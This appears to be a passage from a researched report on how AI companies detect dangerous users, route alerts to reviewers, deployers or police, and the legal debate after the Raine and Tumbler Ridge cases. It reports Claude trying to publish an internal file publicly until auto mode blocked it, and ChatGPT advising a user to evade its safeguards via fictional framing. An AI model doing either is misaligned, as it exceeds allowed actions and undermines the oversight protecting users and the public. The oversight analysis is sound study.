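A detector can do much better if it uses an account's history. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from two million accounts with five conversations each, and the 100 dangerous ones come from 20 people who discuss their plans in all five. Suppose also that the company now alerts a reviewer only when the detector flags at least two of an account's conversations.

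If false flags are independent, the chance that a harmless account gets two or more is about 10 × 0.001², or one in 100,000. That gives 20 false alerts across two million accounts. The rule also catches nearly all of the 20 dangerous people, so the reviewers get about 40 cases, half of them real. Reading an account's history takes longer than reading one message, but at 30 minutes a case, three reviewers could handle them all.

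False flags aren't independent in practice, though. A crime novelist may ask about poisons every day, and a nurse about overdoses. Suppose 1,000 such people account for 3,000 of the 10,000 false flags, with three each. All 1,000 would cross the threshold, and the share of alerts that are real would fall to about 2%.

The rule also depends on dangerous people revealing themselves more than once. If the 100 dangerous conversations came from 100 different people who each mentioned a plan once, the rule would probably catch none of them.

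| How the company decides to send an alert | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged conversation | about 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two flags on an account, independent errors | about 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Two flags, with 1,000 harmless accounts that get repeated flags | about 1,030 | 20 | 1.9% |
| Two flags, but each dangerous person reveals a plan only once | about 20 | probably none | about 0% |

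In the top row, the 90 real alerts could all be about the same 20 people, so part of the gain from scoring accounts is that reviewers stop reading duplicates. A sensible system would probably combine the rules by sending an alert for either a single message with a very high score or a pattern of lower ones. It could also record that a reviewer has cleared the novelist, so that the same books don't produce a new case every week.

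This approach requires the company to keep and analyse more of its users' conversations, including those of the many who never triggered anything. It also works only if the company can tell which conversations belong to the same person.

### What people do with repeated warnings

A reviewer who opens an alert can still misjudge it, and people who see many false alarms tend to stop looking closely. This tendency is often called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the person has to approve actions. Some of the best measurements of it in AI systems come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

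Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when the question seems worth their attention.

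Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

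The testers blocked six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding the testers' review to the classifier gained almost nothing. Testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results have some caveats. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command could not have harmed them. People who had already clicked through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. And Anthropic had a commercial reason to hope for this result, since auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users could be good at catching bad commands only if the testers were extremely unrepresentative of them.

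Many real users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off entirely. How carefully people read warnings makes little difference in these sessions, because they see hardly any.

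Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. A model rather than a person graded the harm.

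How well the experiment carries over depends on the job. A permission prompt interrupts someone doing other work, as a drug warning interrupts a doctor writing a prescription. A safety reviewer is more like a security analyst, whose job is to read alerts. Reviewers are trained, aren't in the middle of coding, and usually have more than a few seconds, so they would probably catch far more than 13.6% of real cases.

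The decline over a session is more worrying for review teams. At five minutes a case, a reviewer reads 96 cases in eight hours and reaches the fiftieth after about four hours. If 0.9% of the alerts are real, the reviewer sees slightly less than one real case a day, and their attention very likely suffers as a result.

A company can measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts by copying Anthropic's method and mixing invented cases with known answers into the queue. If reviewers wrongly dismiss half of them, the detector's 90% detection rate falls to 45% after human review. The test cases take some time to read, but without them a company may only discover a careless dismissal after someone gets hurt.

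### When the provider and the deployer are different firms

So far the detector and the reviewers have belonged to one company. When an employer builds an assistant on another firm's model, the information is split between them:

| Question | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the classifier find? | The category, and often a score | Only what the API returns |
| Who sent the request? | Often just the deployer's account | A named employee or customer |
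| Why might they have sent it? | Little beyond the text itself | Their role, project and colleagues |
| Have others tried the same thing? | Possibly, across many customers | Only within its own product |
| What can the firm do? | Restrict or close the deployer's account | Talk to the person or remove their access |

Suppose the provider's classifier blocks a request for code that breaks into a network. The provider knows that the text looks like an attack, but only the deployer knows whether it came from a security tester on the day of a planned test or from an accountant at three in the morning. Either of them would need both pieces of information to judge the request well.

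One way to connect the two is a user identifier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both have an optional field where a deployer can send a pseudonym for the person behind each request. The provider can then score that person's history without learning their name. If it contacts the deployer, it can include the pseudonym so that the deployer can look up the employee.

Without an identifier for each user, scoring an account's history can produce constant false alerts or miss a dangerous user. Suppose 5,000 employees each have five conversations a day through a single company account. At a false flag rate of 0.1%, the account would get 25 false flags a day, so a rule that sends an alert after two flags would go off every day, even if nobody had done anything wrong. If the provider raised the threshold, one dangerous employee's flags would not stand out in the account's total.

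The provider can also warn the deployer about activity on its account by sending an abuse notice. A useful notice would include the time, the request's identifier, the category and the pseudonym. It also has to reach the right person, because a notice sent to the developer who opened the account two years ago, or to the address that receives the invoices, is not much better than a log entry. The deployer must also have kept its own records long enough to match the request to a person.

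When OpenAI suspends an organisation's access after suspicious cybersecurity activity, as described earlier, the deployer's software immediately receives a "cyber_policy" error, and people will notice that the model has stopped working. But the first person to look into it will probably be an engineer who wants to restore the service.

Some products send guardrail events directly to a security team. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud and Purview, described earlier, do this for applications on Microsoft's platform. This is probably the best of these routes for a company that already has security staff who can act on the warning themselves.

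Sending an alert for every denial can also overwhelm the security team. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a classifier denial. At that rate, a company with 2,000 sessions a day would have about 200 with a denial, most of them presumably harmless. The security team would need a rule for picking out the serious ones, such as an attempt to publish internal files.

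Anthropic describes one such case from its own offices. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The user was the right person to fix the upload, but a security team would probably have wanted to know too, in case the same thing was happening to other people.

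### Flags without a human response: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Much of the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* is about what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but it also alleges that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the crisis and that nobody intervened.

According to the complaint, the systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with one above 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded Adam's age. The complaint alleges that no safeguard ended the conversations, told Adam's parents or made sure that Adam reached a person who could help.

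If these numbers are right, the account's history was far more informative than any single message. Adam's final photograph, taken hours before his death, showed preparations for suicide, and the complaint alleges that it scored 0% for self-harm risk. A system that checked only the latest upload would not have raised an alert, but one that tracked the trend over several months should have done so well before that day.

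The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation as claiming up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm, but as the illustration showed, that figure is little guide to how many alerts would be real. The complaint also attributes the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can run on any text or image. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time. The timing matters because scores calculated after Adam's death would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems had flagged while he was alive.

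In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The filing also said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, according to Carrier Management (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that Adam had also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted.

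OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company called the chats in the complaint selective and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

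These arguments are mostly about who or what caused the death, and they could succeed without settling whether anyone should have seen the flags. The 100 suggestions to seek help all went to Adam, the person in danger. At most, they show that the software detected the subject many times and sent its warnings only to him.

OpenAI may have had no queue for human review of these flags. The review team it described in August 2025 was for threats to others. For people at risk of suicide, it described supportive replies, referrals to helplines and automatic blocking of harmful answers. It acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that ChatGPT's safety training could weaken over a long conversation.

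The volume of alerts is a real obstacle, but it doesn't look insurmountable. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If one user in 100,000 showed a pattern serious enough for an alert, reviewers would get 9,000 cases a week. At 15 minutes each, about 56 full-time reviewers could read them. The true rate could be much higher, but a company could set its threshold to start with the most extreme cases. Those might well include an account with more than 20 self-harm flags in a week.

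OpenAI has since begun sending alerts to parents, and *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) describes the process. When the system detects possible self-harm on a linked teenager's account, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. The company accepts that some alerts will be false and considers that better than staying silent.

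That seems right for this kind of alert, since a false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation, while a missed alert can end in a death. But some teenagers have good reasons not to want a parent to know, and parents could start ignoring the messages if too many are false alarms.

The bigger limitation is that both the parent and the teenager have to agree to link their accounts. The teenager can later remove the link, although the parent then gets a notice. The Oman Observer reported that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described parental controls as hard to set up and "very easy for teens to bypass". Torney also called the new controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. Families who don't know there is a problem seem the least likely to set the controls up.

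Adults can now choose someone to receive alerts as well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case before the contact is notified, and OpenAI aims to do so in under an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

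Telling the user first is honest and gives them a chance to ask for help on their own terms. It might also lead some people to stop writing about how they feel, which would give the detector less relevant text to analyze. The one-hour target matters more for anyone in immediate danger, and meeting it at busy times will depend on how many reviewers are on duty.

The Raine case is now part of a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT in San Francisco. A judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents, which could show what scores OpenAI's systems produced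 at the time and whether any employee saw them.

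## Flagged conversations and the decision to tell the police

The flags in the Raine case may never have reached an employee. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff did read flagged conversations from another ChatGPT user and considered calling the police. The company banned the user but did not call them. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From the flag to the attack

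O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February 2026. According to the letter, an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether it warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI shut down the account but did not refer it because its staff, based on what they could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

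The Wall Street Journal reported a disagreement within OpenAI that O'Leary doesn't mention. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not meet the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

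Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. According to O'Leary, the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

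In the February letter, O'Leary described a more flexible referral rule. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a case can meet the criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under this rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

It is unclear whether the rule changed before the attack. O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", which could mean before the attack, and Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI adopted the new criteria in late 2025, it already had a banned account that met them, and a check of old cases might have led to a referral before the attack. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, later said that OpenAI would recheck old flags and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets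 new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April in a letter to the town's newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

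### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a new allegation in the September complaints that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

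Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations played any role, and said the investigators and the legal department report to him. None of the remarks Bond quotes addresses whether the investigators recommended a referral.

| Question | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal's reporting | Plaintiffs |
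|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff consider telling the police? | Yes, during the review | About a dozen employees debated it | Investigators recommended it |
| Who decided? | Not Lehane | Management | Lehane or a subordinate, with Altman's approval |
| Why was there no report? | No credible and imminent planning found | The company said the activity was below its threshold | Concern for the company's image |

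British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province also alleges that leaders rejected the review team's advice, and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court had yet tested any of these allegations.

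OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' claims. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. A less redacted version of its arguments became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI denies having a therapist's duty to warn and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

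The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version after a run of safe answers and said she would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

The public may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley allowed only narrow redactions, for material such as tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure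 of electronic messages. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The logs should help establish what the reviewers could have read in June 2025. Evidence of what employees said to each other about it would have to come from internal messages or testimony.

### Where the signal failed

OpenAI's handling of the first account met four of the five conditions for reaching someone able to act. The automated system distinguished the account from ordinary use, the conversations reached human reviewers, the company kept records, and all of this happened eight months before the attack.

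The last condition, context and authority, was not met. OpenAI's staff had the messages and could close the account, but they couldn't visit Van Rootselaar or check whether she had access to guns. The police, who could have done both, didn't have the messages. They might also have connected the chats with other signs, such as a mass shooting in a shopping mall that she had allegedly simulated on the gaming platform Roblox. If the plaintiffs are right, the people at OpenAI who judged the threat credible also lacked the authority to tell the police.

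The word "imminent" made an early warning less likely to reach the police. A plan eight months from completion is hard to describe as imminent, yet the police would have had plenty of time to look into it. If a threat must be imminent before it is reported, the police get the warning when they have the least time to act.

The second account involved a different kind of failure. If the June 2025 ban ended her use of the first account, the safe answers she complained about in the autumn must have come through another one. ChatGPT was apparently refusing requests from a person OpenAI had already banned for violent content, but the refusals reached only her, and nobody at the company knew she was back.

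OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. They may help against the claim that ChatGPT assisted the attack, but they help less against the claim that the company should have warned someone, because they suggest that its safeguards repeatedly encountered a problem. How strongly they suggest this depends on what she asked for and when, since requests for sexual content can lead to refusals, as can requests about weapons.

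### The Florida arrest and the two companies' thresholds

Anthropic did report a user to law enforcement in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team made the report. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September.

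The reviewers had an easier decision than OpenAI did, if the published accounts of both cases are accurate. The woman had allegedly named a target, stated an intention and mentioned a weapon. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios, and OpenAI says it found no imminent plan.

The arrest shows that a chatbot company can get a warning to the police within days. Nobody knows whether the woman would have attacked anyone, so it doesn't show that the report prevented a shooting. She was charged with making a written threat, so the message itself was the alleged crime. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her as apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read the message.

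The companies have published these thresholds:

| Rule | Danger covered | Must it be imminent? | What the company says it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Serious physical harm to others | Yes | Reviewers can bring in the police |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Harm to others | Yes, but the user need not reveal a target, means or time | Notifies the police |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Serious harm to people or property | No | May share data with the police where "reasonably necessary" |

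OpenAI's public wording on when to tell the police has barely changed. The risk had to be "credible and imminent" in 2025 and "imminent and credible" in April 2026. Yet by O'Leary's account, the same conversations would have been referred under the new criteria but not under the old ones. The difference is in how reviewers apply the words, which outsiders can't see.

Anthropic's wording comes from its privacy policy. It covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's rule and doesn't require the harm to be imminent, but it only permits the company to report. Neither users nor police can tell from it which conversations Anthropic will pass on.

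### Tarasoff and the argument for a duty to warn

The main legal precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

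American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

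OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It has a reasonable case that its relationship with users differs from a therapist's with patients. A therapist is trained to assess patients, meets them in person and sees perhaps a few dozen at a time. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and most of them never come to any employee's attention.

The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI's employees read these conversations and considered calling the police, which makes the case closer to Tarasoff than it would be if the conversations had only been flagged in a log no one read. Some people also confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist. Corley said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

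If human review creates the duty, though, a company could avoid it by reviewing less. The court in Tarasoff partly dealt with this problem by including dangers a therapist should have recognised. But a court could apply the professional standards of psychotherapy, and few comparable standards exist yet for reading chatbot logs.

Whatever the courts decide, there is also a moral argument that OpenAI should have called the police. It has four premises:

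1. The company knew of a specific danger.
2. It could judge the danger reliably.
3. It could reach someone able to prevent the harm.
4. Reporting would do more good than harm.

If all four premises were true in June 2025, it's hard to see how not telling the police could have been right. A law requiring every company to report is harder to justify, because the premises would have to hold for most of the cases it covers, including the many in which no attack follows.

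### How specific was the danger?

The public evidence on the first premise is mixed. One of the April lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be a category name, even though it sounds specific, and a classifier can put a short story in the wrong category. The Journal's report refers to scenarios, and none of the published accounts of the June 2025 messages mentions a named victim or a date.

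Later reports contain more alarming material. Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. The first premise looks much stronger if she wrote about the device before the ban, but messages sent afterwards would not show what the reviewers knew in June.

OpenAI's motion refers to patients who threaten a "readily identifiable person". A plan to attack an unnamed school might not meet that test. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and did so after the county released him. The court found that the county had no duty to warn because the threat wasn't aimed at an identifiable victim.

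That limit makes sense when the remedy is to warn the victim, since nobody can warn an unknown person. It makes less sense for a report to the police, who can visit the person making the threat if they know who that is. A company may be able to help them identify the user even when it doesn't know who the target is.

OpenAI has used a similar defence over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, because employees had reviewed the account and some reportedly feared real violence.

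### How reliable must the judgement be?

Most users who write about violence never attack anyone, so even careful reviewers will report some harmless people. Fiction makes the reviewers' job harder because a novelist and someone planning an attack may write the same kind of text. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

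The employees' disagreement also suggests that the case was not obvious at the time. OpenAI later said it would now refer the account to the police, which is some evidence that the messages were worrying enough to report, but the company made that judgement knowing about the attack.

A report can be worth making even if the danger is unlikely. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, q the chance that a report would prevent the attack, B the harm an attack would do, and C the harm done by reporting a harmless person. On these terms, a company should report when:

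p > C / (C + qB)

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and reporting would prevent one attack in five, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.05% chance of attacking. These numbers are invented, but the threshold would be low for almost any plausible values, because a mass shooting is so much worse than a needless visit.

The chance that a report prevents an attack, q, depends on how many reports the police receive. Of the users who only just meet a threshold of 0.05%, about 1,999 in 2,000 are harmless. If companies sent the police thousands of such cases, officers would have little time for each, and q might fall from one in five to one in a hundred. The threshold would then rise to about 1%. Requiring a threat to be imminent is one crude way to keep the number of reports manageable. Ranking cases by seriousness and sending a short explanation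 with each would probably work better.

This calculation supports a lower threshold for telling the police than OpenAI used in June 2025, but it doesn't support requiring OpenAI to report every violent message.

### Could the police have stopped it?

OpenAI could have reached the police. It contacted the RCMP soon after the attack, and by the end of February it had promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It isn't clear why it would have needed a direct contact to make one call in June 2025.

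It is much less certain that a call would have prevented the attack. Officers might have spoken to Van Rootselaar and her family, looked for weapons, or arranged a mental health assessment. They might also have left after she told them she was writing a story. A single visit in June could have had no effect by February, eight months later.

In Tarasoff, the psychologist did tell the police, but the officers who met Poddar misjudged him and let him go. The same could happen after a chatbot company reports a user, particularly if the report contains only a few alarming quotations and no account of what came before them.

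The moral argument for telling the police doesn't depend on certainty that they would have succeeded. In June 2025, the RCMP was in a far better position than OpenAI to find out whether the danger was real. Winning a lawsuit is harder, since the plaintiffs will normally have to show that the company's silence was a cause of the deaths.

### Costs to people who are not dangerous

The last premise is the hardest to assess because the harms fall mostly on people whose cases never make the news. If a company wrongly reports someone, armed officers may come to their door, and relatives or employers may find out. The conversation may also contain facts about the person's health or family that are unrelated to violence.

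Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, adds a constitutional objection in an Epoch Times opinion piece about Canada's proposed online safety law. Police normally need a judge's permission to obtain private messages, but they may get the same material without it if companies hand over conversations voluntarily. Requiring companies to report would strengthen this objection, because they would be acting on the state's orders.

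A company can limit the damage by having a trained person review each case and by sending only the messages that are relevant to the threat. The police could ask a judge for the rest. But sending less gives officers less context for judging the threat, so the company has to choose the messages carefully.

Reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. A person with violent thoughts may be safer telling a chatbot than telling nobody, especially if it suggests a counsellor. After the Florida arrest, the sheriff told users that "you are never truly anonymous". Some who heard this will be less willing to type their thoughts, including many who were never going to hurt anyone. The earlier formula leaves out this harm because it affects people whom no company reports.

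Therapists have worked under rules like Tarasoff's for decades and patients still see them, which is somewhat reassuring. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while chatbot companies tend to put theirs in a privacy policy. A short notice in the conversation when a user starts to describe violence would be fairer, though it would also tip off anyone planning an attack.

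Dangerous users can move to another service. If OpenAI is right, Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after a run of safe answers, without any threat of a police report. A ban also stops the company from monitoring the account that concerned it. These are reasons to apply one rule to all the large chatbots, and to decide whether to refer a user to the police before closing the account.

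A police visit is more dangerous for some people than for others, such as someone in a psychotic episode or from a community with good reason to fear the police. Classifiers may also wrongly flag slang, song lyrics or religious language, leading to more false reports about some groups. Human reviewers can correct these mistakes or repeat them. A company could look for this disparity by comparing how often reports about different groups turn out to be wrong, but it would need to hear back from the police and hold sensitive data about its users.

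Some reports could go to a mental health crisis team instead of the police. The team may be more useful than an armed officer if the user is distressed and has no clear plan. But in some places, only the police will visit in the middle of the night.

None of these objections seems strong enough to justify silence when a user names a target and a weapon, as in Florida. They are stronger against reporting people for violent scenarios alone, which may be all OpenAI had in June 2025.

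### Mandatory referral in Canada and elsewhere

After the shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its rules or face legislation. Eby called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that other experts urged caution about a new reporting law.

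Canada's *Bill C-34*, which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026, would not require chatbot companies to tell the police about a threat. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, section 51 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans.

This might help a user who is frightened by their own thoughts. But the warning would still go only to the user, who could close the window. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times.

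Section 58 would require each regulated chatbot company to give a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The section covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury. This test is broader than OpenAI's published rule because it doesn't mention imminence, but it only determines what a company must disclose.

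These disclosures would let the regulator compare companies and ask why one reports far more often than another. They would do less to reveal unequal policing, because the bill doesn't require a breakdown of who was reported and companies would have to leave personal information out of their plans.

The bill would require social media companies that take down content inciting violence to preserve it, with related data, for a year. The chatbot provisions contain no matching duty, so a company that banned a user like Van Rootselaar could delete the conversations unless some other rule required it to keep them.

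A future government could probably still require companies to report users to the police without passing another act. Section 52 would oblige companies to take any measures set out in regulations for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) expressed concern to a parliamentary committee in December about the number of issues left to regulation.

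Neilson expects the bill to increase reports even without a duty to report. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global revenue, so a company may pass doubtful cases to the police to protect itself. That could happen, but the bill doesn't penalise a company for failing to notify the police, and section 51 refers the user to a crisis service without passing the conversation to anyone. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may put more pressure on companies to report than the bill does.

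The government's legal analysis, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. A duty to report would raise a stronger concern about searches. British Columbia still wants such a duty. Niki Sharma, then its attorney general, welcomed the bill but promised to keep pressing for "a national reporting threshold", according to the B.C. government (2026). The bill was still in committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

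Some governments already require other kinds of reports. Canada requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. That rule is easier to apply because the material is illegal in itself, while judging a message about violence means predicting whether the person will act. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to a duty to warn, since it requires hosting services, such as social networks, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It's less clear that this covers a private conversation with a chatbot. China's deep synthesis rules, described earlier, do cover chatbots, but their reporting duty isn't specific to threats of violence.

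In the United States, the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University cases may lead courts to rule on whether companies have a duty to tell the police before legislators address the question. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that such incidents show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Courts can award damages after a death, but they are poorly suited to writing a reporting threshold that reviewers could apply to thousands of conversations. A legislature or regulator could write one and decide which police unit receives the reports and what each report must contain.

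## What must be reported to authorities, and whether a successful block counts

Several governments have written reporting rules for AI companies, but most apply only after serious harm. If a guardrail stops a dangerous request and nobody gets hurt, the company usually doesn't have to report it. The few exceptions cover events such as a model deceiving its developer or a chatbot referring a suicidal user to a helpline.

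### Serious incidents, hazards and near misses

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the list:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
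- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, uses "incident" for an event that causes harm and "hazard" for one that could. A near miss is a hazard that almost became an incident. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

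Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to poison a relative:

| What happens | What it is |
|---|---|
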